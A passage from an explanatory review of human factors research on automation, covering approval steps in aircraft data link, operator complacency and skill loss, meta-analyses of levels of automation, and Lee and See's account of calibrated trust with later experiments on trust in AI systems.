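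A designer who keeps the machine at level 4 or 5 still has to decide how the person will carry out its suggestion. This question arose with data link, which sends a controller's instructions to an aircraft as digital messages instead of speech. A pilot might read a message and enter the new route into the flight computer by hand, or press an "accept" button that loads it automatically. The button is quicker and prevents typing mistakes.

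Parasuraman and colleagues reported that the single button let more errors through than fuller manual entry. A pilot who types in an altitude has to read it and may notice if it makes no sense. The National Research Council had given the same reason for recommending that people carry out a machine's suggestions by hand or by voice. It also advised that messages affecting control of the aircraft should never load unless the pilot actively chooses to load them.

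The evidence came from *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), which studied how well pilots detected problems with instructions sent by data link. It distinguished two kinds of problem. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is unsuitable or impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries it out in an undesirable way.

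In Olson and Sarter's (2001) *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have refused. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

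Having to give permission did not protect these pilots, because they did not know what they were permitting. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. Reading the message more carefully would help with an impossible altitude, but it would help less with an implementation conflict, where the message is correct and the problem lies in what the flight computer does with it.

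Too much trust in the automation does not explain the results either. Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected conflicts less well when they had high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems. Pilots may therefore approve a machine's action because they trust the person who requested it.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), indicated instead that automatic loading may be better than manual entry for detecting errors. Hahn and Hansman gave pilots unacceptable instructions and measured whether the pilots noticed. They suggested that automatic loading relieves pilots of some mental work, which leaves them free to consider what an instruction would mean for the flight.

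Both explanations are plausible, and which one applies may depend on the error. Typing an altitude draws a pilot's attention to that number, but the pilot may still not think about the storm along the new route. The finding about the "accept" button is therefore a good reason to test an approval step before relying on it, but only weak evidence that making people do more work will always make them more careful. It is also uncertain whether the more demanding checkpoints that Islam and colleagues proposed for their literature review tool would make its users more careful.

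### Objections to a single scale

Critics object to the ten levels for putting machine autonomy and human control at opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) calls this view "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes separate scales for human control and computer automation, and argues that designers should usually aim high on both.

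Shneiderman cites cameras as one example of a highly automated device whose users still feel in control. A modern camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. He also cites surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

He accepts that some systems, such as airbags and pacemakers, should have high automation and little human control because they must act faster than a person could. This agrees with the exception Parasuraman and colleagues make for urgent decisions. He also warns against excessive automation, citing a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. The manual did not describe the system, and pilots had no training in overriding it.

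The four-function model already accounts for part of this objection. In its terms, the camera has high automation for analysing the light and setting the lens, but low automation for deciding what to photograph. The 1998 panel recommended a similar combination for air traffic control, with extensive automation of information and a person making the risky decisions.

Shneiderman acknowledges that the four functions refine the scale, but says its underlying message is still that full automation is the goal. This is unfair to the model, which requires designers to justify high levels of decision automation. It better describes how some people have used the scale. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan himself, who was surprised that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". In a 2012 report, the US Defense Science Board called the levels unproductive as a scientific basis for planning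 future development.

Separating the four functions does not fully resolve the objection, because the trade-off remains within the scale for decisions. Suppose one email program moves suspected junk mail to a folder for 30 days and another deletes it permanently. If both act without asking and then inform the user, both are at level 7. The user of the first program has much more control, because they can easily reverse a mistake. The ten levels measure whether a person can stop an action beforehand, but not whether they can undo it.

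Critics of the scale also disagree about what should replace it. Shneiderman rejects the idea, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, that computers should be users' teammates or "co-active partners". He thinks computers should support human activity and people should remain clearly responsible for the results. He acknowledges that designs combining high automation with high human control are still at the research frontier for complex and poorly understood tasks.

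Another criticism is that models of this kind may not predict what happens at work. The human factors researcher Kaber had questioned the evidence for their predictions, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of what he wrote. They accept that models based on how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where the outcome probably also depends on other things. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers face in real ones.

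## Experiments on whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

The 2000 model predicts that people recover less well from a failure when the machine has been making the decisions. Bainbridge (1983) had already raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest harder. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators control continuous processes such as those in a nuclear reactor, and took some examples from aircraft.

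### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge began with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. They also have to watch the machine and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

The skill of controlling a plant by hand fades without use. An experienced operator can move the plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner tends to overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. This operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If the output starts to swing, the operator may not know whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections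 are too strong.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine within a minute doesn't have time to do this.

Watching the machine is difficult too. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often try to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Royal Majesty's officers did much the same when they copied positions from a receiver that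 was displaying a warning.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that designers make automation fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than specific responses. The last irony she described was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

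Bainbridge supported these points with reasoning and examples more than with measurements. The effects she described develop at different speeds. Attention can fade within half an hour, so researchers can study it in a laboratory in an afternoon, but the loss of a skill built up over a career is much harder to test.

### Monitoring a machine that behaves consistently

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch the failures of an automated monitor. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at the right level by hand, while automation monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions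 that the automation missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described the design in more detail. The participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

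For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant: the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half of this group, and nine of the 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Over 20 minutes, the alternating automation left nine malfunctions for the participant to catch. The constant automation left either four or 14, which also averages nine across the two halves of the group.

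The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the alternating group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Its detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. To the researchers' surprise, the constant group's detection rate did not differ significantly whether the automation caught 14 malfunctions or nine, so people had stopped watching closely even when it missed almost half of them.

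For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a complete failure. The constant group then improved but still performed worse than the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues explained these results with an idea from the psychologist Langer. People may form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and repetition then strengthens that view. Automation that keeps changing gives them a reason to reconsider.

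In the second experiment in the 1993 article, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. The constant-reliability group in the main experiment was therefore probably able to spot the malfunctions but was attending to something else.

The constant group could probably have monitored the gauges better without doing worse on the joystick and fuel tasks. The experimenters had told both groups to focus on those two tasks, and both did them about equally well, yet the alternating group monitored the gauges better.

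These experiments support the 2000 model's claim that people can become complacent about automation, but they do not show that complacency increases with the level of automation. The machine did the same job in every condition, and only its reliability changed.

The experiments also offer designers no easy remedy. A company could make its automation fail more often to keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it. Giving operators the task back from time to time would avoid this loss of trust.

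### Taking the task back

Another experiment in the 1992 report examined what happens when people regularly take a task back from a machine. Twenty-four young adults performed the same three types of task. Three groups of six did all three by hand for ten minutes, had one automated for the next ten, and then did all three by hand again. Each of these groups had a different task automated. A fourth group had no automation and did an unrelated task in the middle period. All four groups went through their sequence four times.

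While a task was automated, the computer occasionally performed it slightly badly, for example by letting the target drift. Participants later reported noticing 50 per cent of these lapses in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauge task and 25 per cent in the fuel task. Even so, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed the task by hand. Poor monitoring therefore does not always lead to poor recovery.

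The result is encouraging only for short breaks. With six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The participants also took over a working system on a schedule, whereas the operators Bainbridge described had to take over without warning when the plant already had a fault.

*Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviewed later work on adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In his part of the article, Parasuraman wrote that experiments had shown adaptive automation could at least partly reduce complacency and the loss of situation awareness. Researchers had not settled whether the system or the user should decide when to move tasks.

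### Pooling 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to test whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. They compared conditions by degree of automation, which increases when a machine gets more authority or takes over a later function, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

A year earlier, in the article with Hancock and colleagues, Wickens had predicted that a higher degree of automation would improve people's performance in routine conditions and lower their workload. It would also reduce their situation awareness and make them perform worse when the automation fails. He attributed these drawbacks to people relying too much on the machine and remembering actions less well when they did not come up with them.

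The 18 experiments measured performance in different ways, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, and ranked the results according to which differences were statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

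If an experiment compared three degrees of automation and people recovered significantly worse from a failure at each higher degree, the correlation for recovery would be −1. If none of the differences were significant, it would be 0.

The pooled results followed the predicted pattern. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload improved less consistently, but situation awareness and performance after a failure tended to get worse. These declines seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This boundary matches the 2000 model, in which high automation is more acceptable for information than for decisions.

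A ranking shows the direction of an effect but not its size. An experiment in which people took two extra seconds to recover could get the same value as one in which they took two extra minutes. A designer needs to know the size to weigh the harm, which occurs only when the automation fails, against the benefits the rest of the time.

Suppose a bakery lets its oven controller choose baking times instead of only suggesting them. This saves $20 on every normal day, but the staff get out of practice, so each controller failure costs $3,000 more than it would have before. If the controller fails once in 300 days, the bakery saves $5,980 on the other 299 days and comes out $2,980 ahead. If it fails once in 100 days, the bakery saves $1,980 on the other 99 days and ends up $1,020 behind.

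A more reliable controller would fail less often, but it would also give staff less practice. Suppose failures fall from one in 100 days to one in 300, and the extra cost of each failure triples to $9,000. Over 300 days, the bakery would have a net loss of $3,020, compared with $3,060 with the less reliable controller, so the improvement would save it almost nothing. This example illustrates Bainbridge's final irony, although no experiment has established that the cost of a failure grows this quickly.

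### Professional operators in realistic simulators

Wickens warned in 2013 that it might be too simple to expect more automation to make failures harder to handle. He and his colleagues had reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation could improve routine performance without necessarily making people respond worse to failures. He suggested that clear displays might protect people, as might training them to understand how the automation works and to expect the unexpected. He cited an experiment by Kaber and colleagues in which sounds and visual signals improved people's performance in supervising a remotely operated rover and reduced their loss of situation awareness.

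Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more serious objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubted that results from students with a few hours' training applied to people who run complex systems for a living. Only four of the 18 pooled experiments included participants who were not students, and one of these four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise.

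They presented the results of those four experiments and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator. The table shows the correlations between the degree of automation and four outcomes. A dash means there was no value.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after return to manual control | Workload | Situation awareness |
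|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.816 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

These results show little of the pattern from the student experiments. Automation improved routine performance only for the airline pilots, and worsened it for the military personnel working outside their expertise. The nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, and Jamieson and Skraaning reported that this effect was large.

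The table has much less information about failures. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers has a value for performance after a return to manual control, and that value is 0. The evidence shows that the routine benefits and the loss of awareness do not appear reliably among professionals, but it hardly tests whether professionals recover worse from a failure, which is the most important part of the claim.

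A value of 0 means that the experimenters found no statistically significant ordering, but a small experiment can miss a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning used the same ranking method so that their results would be comparable, but they doubted whether it could support conclusions about the effects of automation.

Kaber shared some of these doubts about the evidence but still defended using levels. He argued that they were handy and that human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers, though he wanted more detailed models. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not very handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They suspected that the concept of levels was itself flawed, in which case more detail would not help.

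Airlines' experience somewhat supports this suspicion. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. A cockpit with only the autopilot on is not clearly more or less automated than one with only the automatic throttle on. If these combinations have no natural order, it has no definite meaning to say that failures get harder to handle at higher levels.

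Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the pooled results could help designers when the work is simple, so the disagreement is mostly about how far the results extend. One likely reason for the difference is that professionals already understand the process they control, so they need less practice during the experiment to know what is happening. A student who has just learned a simulated task may depend much more on that practice.

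Professional experience does not always make people more careful with automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of research on complacency, describes computer experiments by Riley in which participants sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target. They could hand the sorting to automation that was right either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

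The displays may also matter. Automation that works through a plant's procedures might show operators which step it has reached and why, leaving them better informed than before. This would fit the nuclear operators' results and Wickens's suggestion about displays, but the five experiments cannot confirm it because their participants and tasks differed as well as their equipment.

A better test would put professional operators in a realistic simulator, vary how much of the decision-making is automated, and then make the automation fail without warning. Even this would not capture the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Students in the laboratory have no long-standing skill to lose, and licensed operators arrive with skills that a short experiment would not erode. Testing for this loss would mean following people for years as they worked with different amounts of automation.

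### Whether complacency is a matter of character

Accident reports often describe complacency as a failing of the person. *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993) quotes a captain who reported his own crew for it. Air traffic control had told the crew to cross a point at 24,000 feet, and the crew had programmed this into the flight computer. The captain then entered a new cruising speed and altitude on a different page, which deleted the restriction. Neither pilot had the page open that would have shown this, and the aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain thought that confidence in the aircraft had made the crew "moderately complacent", but the computer had deleted an instruction without an obvious warning, which seems at least as good an explanation.

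Singh and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure whether some people are more inclined to complacency than others. It had 16 scored statements about everyday automation, such as cash machines, medical scanners and cruise control. People rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, so total scores could range from 16 to 80. The average among 139 students was about 58. When 44 of them answered the questionnaire again three months later, their scores were very similar.

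Singh and colleagues distinguished the potential for complacency, which is an attitude, from complacent behaviour. They suggested that the attitude might cause trouble only when combined with other conditions, such as a heavy workload, tiredness or unfamiliar equipment. A stable score for the attitude therefore does not show that someone will monitor a machine badly.

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) compared complacency scores with actual monitoring. Twenty-four non-pilots did the joystick, fuel and gauge tasks, with automation of constant or varying reliability. When reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while people with low scores caught only 18.7 per cent.

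The evidence for this surprising result is thin. If the 24 participants were evenly divided by reliability and by score, each group had about six people, so one or two unusually attentive people could have produced much of the difference. Another result from the same experiment conflicts with this one. Among the high scorers, those with higher scores tended to detect fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.42. Differences in score would therefore account for about 18 per cent of the variation in detection within that group.

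Both results could be true. People moderately favourable to automation might monitor it better than both sceptics and the greatest enthusiasts. Sceptics might also ignore the automated gauges to concentrate on the manual tasks. With so few participants, chance is just as plausible an explanation.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* reaches the opposite conclusion, that personality does help determine who becomes complacent. It describes a study in which people with high scores on the complacency scale were also more prone to boredom (a correlation of 0.596) and to everyday mental lapses (0.709). These correlations are much stronger than the one Singh found, but they only compare questionnaires with each other, and a person's answers can agree across questionnaires without predicting how well they watch a gauge.

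These mixed findings are a poor basis for choosing operators by their attitudes or blaming an accident on a complacent personality. In Singh's experiment, rejecting high scorers on the questionnaire would have excluded the people who monitored better. Changing the working conditions had a more consistent effect. Without being selected for carefulness, people monitored well when the automation's reliability varied or when they had no other task.

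## Lee and See's account of appropriate trust, and its critics

In Singh's experiment, people with high complacency scores caught more of the automation's failures than people with low scores. Lee and See suggested, as a possibility to investigate, that generally trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a machine is working. They cited research in which people with a high propensity to trust predicted other people's trustworthiness better than people with a low propensity. The idea fits the main argument of their 2004 review, that designers should want people's trust to match what a machine can do, which sometimes means less trust.

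### From belief to reliance

Lee and See adapted a theory by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. In their version, a person forms beliefs about a machine from experience and from what others say. These beliefs lead to trust, which is partly a feeling. Trust contributes to an intention to rely on the machine, and the person may or may not act on that intention.

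Suppose a gardener watches a neighbour's robot mower turn neatly at the edge of a flower bed. She comes to believe that it avoids flowers, trusts it, decides to borrow it on Saturday, and lets it cut her lawn. She could trust the mower just as much and still decide against using it, because she is confident that she would do a better job by hand or finds that setting it up takes more effort than cutting the grass. If guests were due in ten minutes, she might want to use it but not have time to set it up. A heavy workload could instead lead her to use a mower she does not fully trust.

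Lee and See link beliefs to intention, as the Technology Acceptance Model does, but they put trust between the two and also ask whether the machine deserves that trust.

Lee and See consider self-confidence especially important. In one experiment they review, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were more confident of finding their own way. In another, participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though it was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

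Reliance also affects later trust, because using a machine is often the only way to find out how well it works. Two gardeners with almost the same opinion of the mower can therefore come to trust it to very different degrees. One tries it, sees a tidy lawn, and trusts it more, while the other keeps cutting by hand and learns nothing that could change their mind. Accepting a technology can thus be a necessary step towards using it appropriately. But people check a machine less often once they trust it, so their trust may keep growing even if it occasionally fails.

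### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how trust in a system can differ from its capability. One is calibration, which is how closely the two match. Suppose a phone app identifies birds correctly from their song 80% of the time. A birdwatcher who expects it to be right 95% of the time trusts it too much, and one who expects 50% trusts it too little.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the birdwatcher has three apps.

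| App | Correct identifications in 100 | Correct identifications she expects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 |
| B | 75 | 75 |
| C | 55 | 70 |

She expects an average of 75 correct identifications, which is also the true average, so her trust seems perfectly calibrated overall. But the apps' accuracy varies by 40 points and her trust by only 10, so she trusts the best app too little and the worst one too much.

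Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of a system or a particular moment. If an app recognises songs well but alarm calls badly, and the birdwatcher trusts it equally with both, her trust has low functional specificity. If the app works well on still mornings but badly in wind, and she trusts it just as much when the wind rises, her trust has low temporal specificity.

These distinctions help explain some of the earlier examples. The invoice clerk who checked only handwritten figures had trust with high functional specificity, while the clerk who approved everything trusted the program as a whole. The trust that the Royal Majesty's officers had in GPS was low in temporal specificity, because it reflected years of good service and did not fall when the receiver lost its signal.

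In at least some conditions, people can base their trust in each part of an automated system on how that part performs, which is called functional specificity. Lee and See cite experiments with simulated industrial plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Temporal specificity may be harder to achieve because trust takes time to adjust. Suppose a machine's accuracy drops from 95 to 60 per cent, and each day its user's expectation moves halfway towards the new figure. After one day the user still expects 77.5 per cent, and after two days about 69 per cent. If an engineer then repairs the machine, the user will go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

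### Performance, process and purpose

People can base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what it does and how well it has done so far. Process is how it works. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

A farmer might trust an irrigation system because her vegetables have grown well for two summers, which is evidence of its performance. She might also know that it opens a valve when the soil gets too dry, which is its process, and that its designers intended it for vegetables in sandy soil, which is its purpose. If she moved to a farm with heavy clay, her two good summers would be a poor guide, but she would have reason to be careful because she knows the system's purpose.

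Lee and See argue that trust is more stable when it has several bases. They also report that an error's predictability can matter as much as its size. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant error. This reaction is often reasonable. For example, a cook can correct for kitchen scales that always read 50 grams too high, but not for scales that are wrong by a different amount each time.

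Trust between people often starts with the other person's performance and only later extends to their motives. Trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read about the automation's purpose and had great faith in it before they had seen much of its performance.

Purpose is also where the comparison with people is weakest. A friend who cares about someone may find another way to help when the original plan fails. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies its designers' intentions. They note that people may still attribute motives to a machine that talks, and therefore advise designers to evaluate human-like features carefully.

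Appearance can raise trust without indicating capability. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its speed, a postal address and photographs of the organisation. They also report that pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

Lee and See tell designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing how the automation has performed in different situations, displaying its intermediate results and explaining its intended use. They also suggest that a simpler machine might sometimes be better than a more capable one that people cannot understand.

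Suppose a complex program makes 5 errors in 100 cases, but its users understand it so poorly that they catch only one. A simpler program makes 10 errors in the same cases, but its users catch eight. Four errors get through with the complex program and two with the simpler one. If nobody can check the output, the complex program is better, because 5 errors get through instead of 10. So how much accuracy is worth giving up for a machine people can understand depends on whether anyone can act on that understanding.

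### Trust in place of supervision

Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". They took this idea from research on organisations. For example, a manager who cannot watch staff in another country has to trust them. Lee and See argue that trust similarly guides people's reliance on automation they cannot fully understand.

Lee and See also connect this argument to the four functions in the 2000 model. People can observe information-gathering automation without relying on it. If a program highlights possible targets on a screen, an operator can compare the highlights with the original picture. But an operator who controls a pump by hand cannot see how well an automatic controller would have controlled it. They suggest this may be one reason why trust does not fully recover when a controller becomes more reliable.

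If people see less of a machine's performance, they have to rely more on what they know about its process and purpose. Much of this information comes from manuals, training, advertising and colleagues, and it may be wrong. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

This argument explains well why trust matters more for autonomous systems, but a more autonomous machine is not always harder to observe. A dishwasher works unattended behind a closed door, yet its owner sees the results every time. A program that invests someone's pension may publish every transaction, but that person might not know for 30 years whether it did well. People depend more on process and purpose when they cannot see the results, or see them too late to respond.

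The argument also has to change when nobody can intervene. A driver does not decide during a crash whether to rely on the airbag, so the driver's trust at that moment makes no difference. People made that decision earlier, when engineers chose the design, regulators approved it and the driver bought the car. Lee and See recognise part of this point when they advise giving automation the final authority for some time-critical decisions, because operators may not have time to switch it on.

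Where no human can intervene, people decide whether to trust a system when they choose whether and where to deploy it, rather than each time it is used. That single decision may affect thousands of uses. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot often gets stuck in crowded corridors, and 50 of its 1,000 monthly trips would take it into a crowd. A porter who sends out the robot each time can look into the corridor and wait for it to clear. If the robot sets off by itself, the manager has to know in advance that it often fails in crowds and plan around them, perhaps by allowing deliveries only at night.

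The manager also has the advantage of time to collect evidence. Lee and See expect trust to matter most when uncertainty and complexity make it impractical to evaluate the options exhaustively. A hospital could test its robot for months before deploying it and then rely mainly on measured performance. The claim that trust matters more as autonomy increases is therefore strongest for machines that people can still overrule but cannot easily observe, and for deployment decisions with little test evidence. A deployment decision backed by good evidence may have greater consequences than a decision during use but depend less on trust.

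### Measuring whether trust is appropriate

Researchers do not agree on what appropriate trust is. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 articles, selected from 1,697 published between 2012 and June 2022. Some of these articles define appropriate trust as following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Others define it as a match between how well a system performs and how well a person thinks it performs, or as having justified beliefs about the system.

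Mehrotra and colleagues sort these definitions by whether they concern a person's beliefs, intentions or actions. They give the example of Mary, who has an accurate GPS device but does not think it is trustworthy. She uses it anyway because she does not know the route. Mary's belief is wrong, since she trusts the device too little, but her action is right. A questionnaire would therefore show a problem with her trust that someone watching her drive would not see.

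Nearly 40 per cent of the articles measured trust by what people reported, about 26 per cent by how they behaved, and nearly 20 per cent by both. The remaining 14 per cent included no user study with either measure.

Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. Suppose researchers count how often people accept an AI program's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. An expert who ignores the program and always knows the answer would get a perfect score, because their answers would match the program's exactly when it was right. The score would measure the expert's knowledge rather than their trust in the program.

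The experiments also differ from ordinary use. Of the 46 user studies in the review, about two-thirds recruited people without special expertise, and a third measured trust only once. Most included some form of risk, usually points or a bonus that participants could lose. Only one used an inherently dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. Since trust involves vulnerability, Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that participants with nothing at stake show trust at all.

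### What changes people's trust

About 52 per cent of the articles that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed tried to make trust more appropriate by making the system more transparent, for example with explanations or confidence scores. Experiments with automated cars suggest that giving people information in advance can make their trust more stable.

In two driving-simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 participants, a car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. In the first experiment, the car suddenly malfunctioned for about half of the participants and stopped safely at the side of the road. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the car next overtook successfully. When the car did not malfunction, trust rose gradually over the drive.

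In the second experiment, some participants learned beforehand that reflections could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car later malfunctioned, their average trust hardly changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among participants without this preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Telling people about the car's weaknesses did not significantly reduce their trust at the start of the drive.

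This is encouraging for designers who worry that telling people about a system's limitations will put them off. But each group in the second experiment had only 11 to 13 people, and participants received the explanation together with practice, so either the explanation or the practice could have made the difference. The experiments also measured how trust changed without establishing how much trust the car deserved. A return to the earlier level is good only if that level was right. Steadily rising trust could mean that drivers were learning how well the car worked, or that they were becoming complacent.

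*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with performance more directly. XAI, or explainable AI, gives people information about how it reached its output. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each assessed 15 AI predictions about whether a mark on the skin was a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. They saw a picture of the mark, the model's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction.

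Participants received one of five introductions to the model. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the model's prediction.

Ventura and colleagues had expected that learning about the limitation would produce the best-calibrated trust, and the results partly supported this. They compared people's ratings with six measures of the model's performance. The group that learned about the limitation differed significantly from the group with no examples in three of the six comparisons for trust in individual predictions, and in four of the six for estimates of accuracy. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable effect once the researchers accounted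 for differences between participants. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made little difference.

The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Ventura and colleagues divided the cases into five sets, and the model's performance differed between them. The set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's performance, and the introduction added only about 3 per cent.

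This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70 out of 100 whatever they see. If the model is right in 50 per cent of one set and 75 per cent of another, their ratings will be off by 20 points in the first set and 5 in the second. Which set people saw would explain all of the variation in their errors, even though nobody had learned anything from the cases. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets explained 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introductions a further 5.4 per cent, so the two had roughly similar effects.

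People's calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. One likely reason is that only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could not find out which predictions were wrong. The result shows that repeated use may not be enough to improve calibration when users never find out whether the system was right, but it does not show that people fail to learn from feedback.

Participants also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, considering it trustworthy and estimating its accuracy. Correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Even when researchers define the concepts carefully, participants may give much the same answer to each question.

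### What level of trust is right

Designers who want appropriate trust need to know when people trust a system too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to interpret scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire of nine statements about matters such as a system's competence and risks. On its scale of 1 to 5, they suggested that a score of 2.30 or less indicates too little trust, 2.31 to 3.60 adequate trust, and 3.61 or more too much.

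Beltrão and colleagues developed these ranges from surveys of 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 people about paying by facial recognition. Participants watched a short video about the technology but did not use it. They answered the questionnaire and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers combined descriptions whose scores did not differ significantly, which left four groups, and calculated the ranges from the groups' average scores.

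The ranges show how people's scores correspond to their own descriptions of their trust, but not whether that trust is justified. Beltrão and colleagues decided in advance that moderate trust is usually best and complete trust may be excessive. They did not compare the scores with how well either technology worked. Suppose one payment system charges the wrong person once in 100 payments and another does so once in a million. Someone who scores 3.7 for both would count as overtrusting both, although the second makes 10,000 times fewer errors.

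This also departs from Lee and See's account, in which the right level of trust rises with capability. Beltrão and colleagues cite Lee and See's concept of resolution to support the ranges, but they use "resolution" to mean the match between trust and capability, which Lee and See call calibration.

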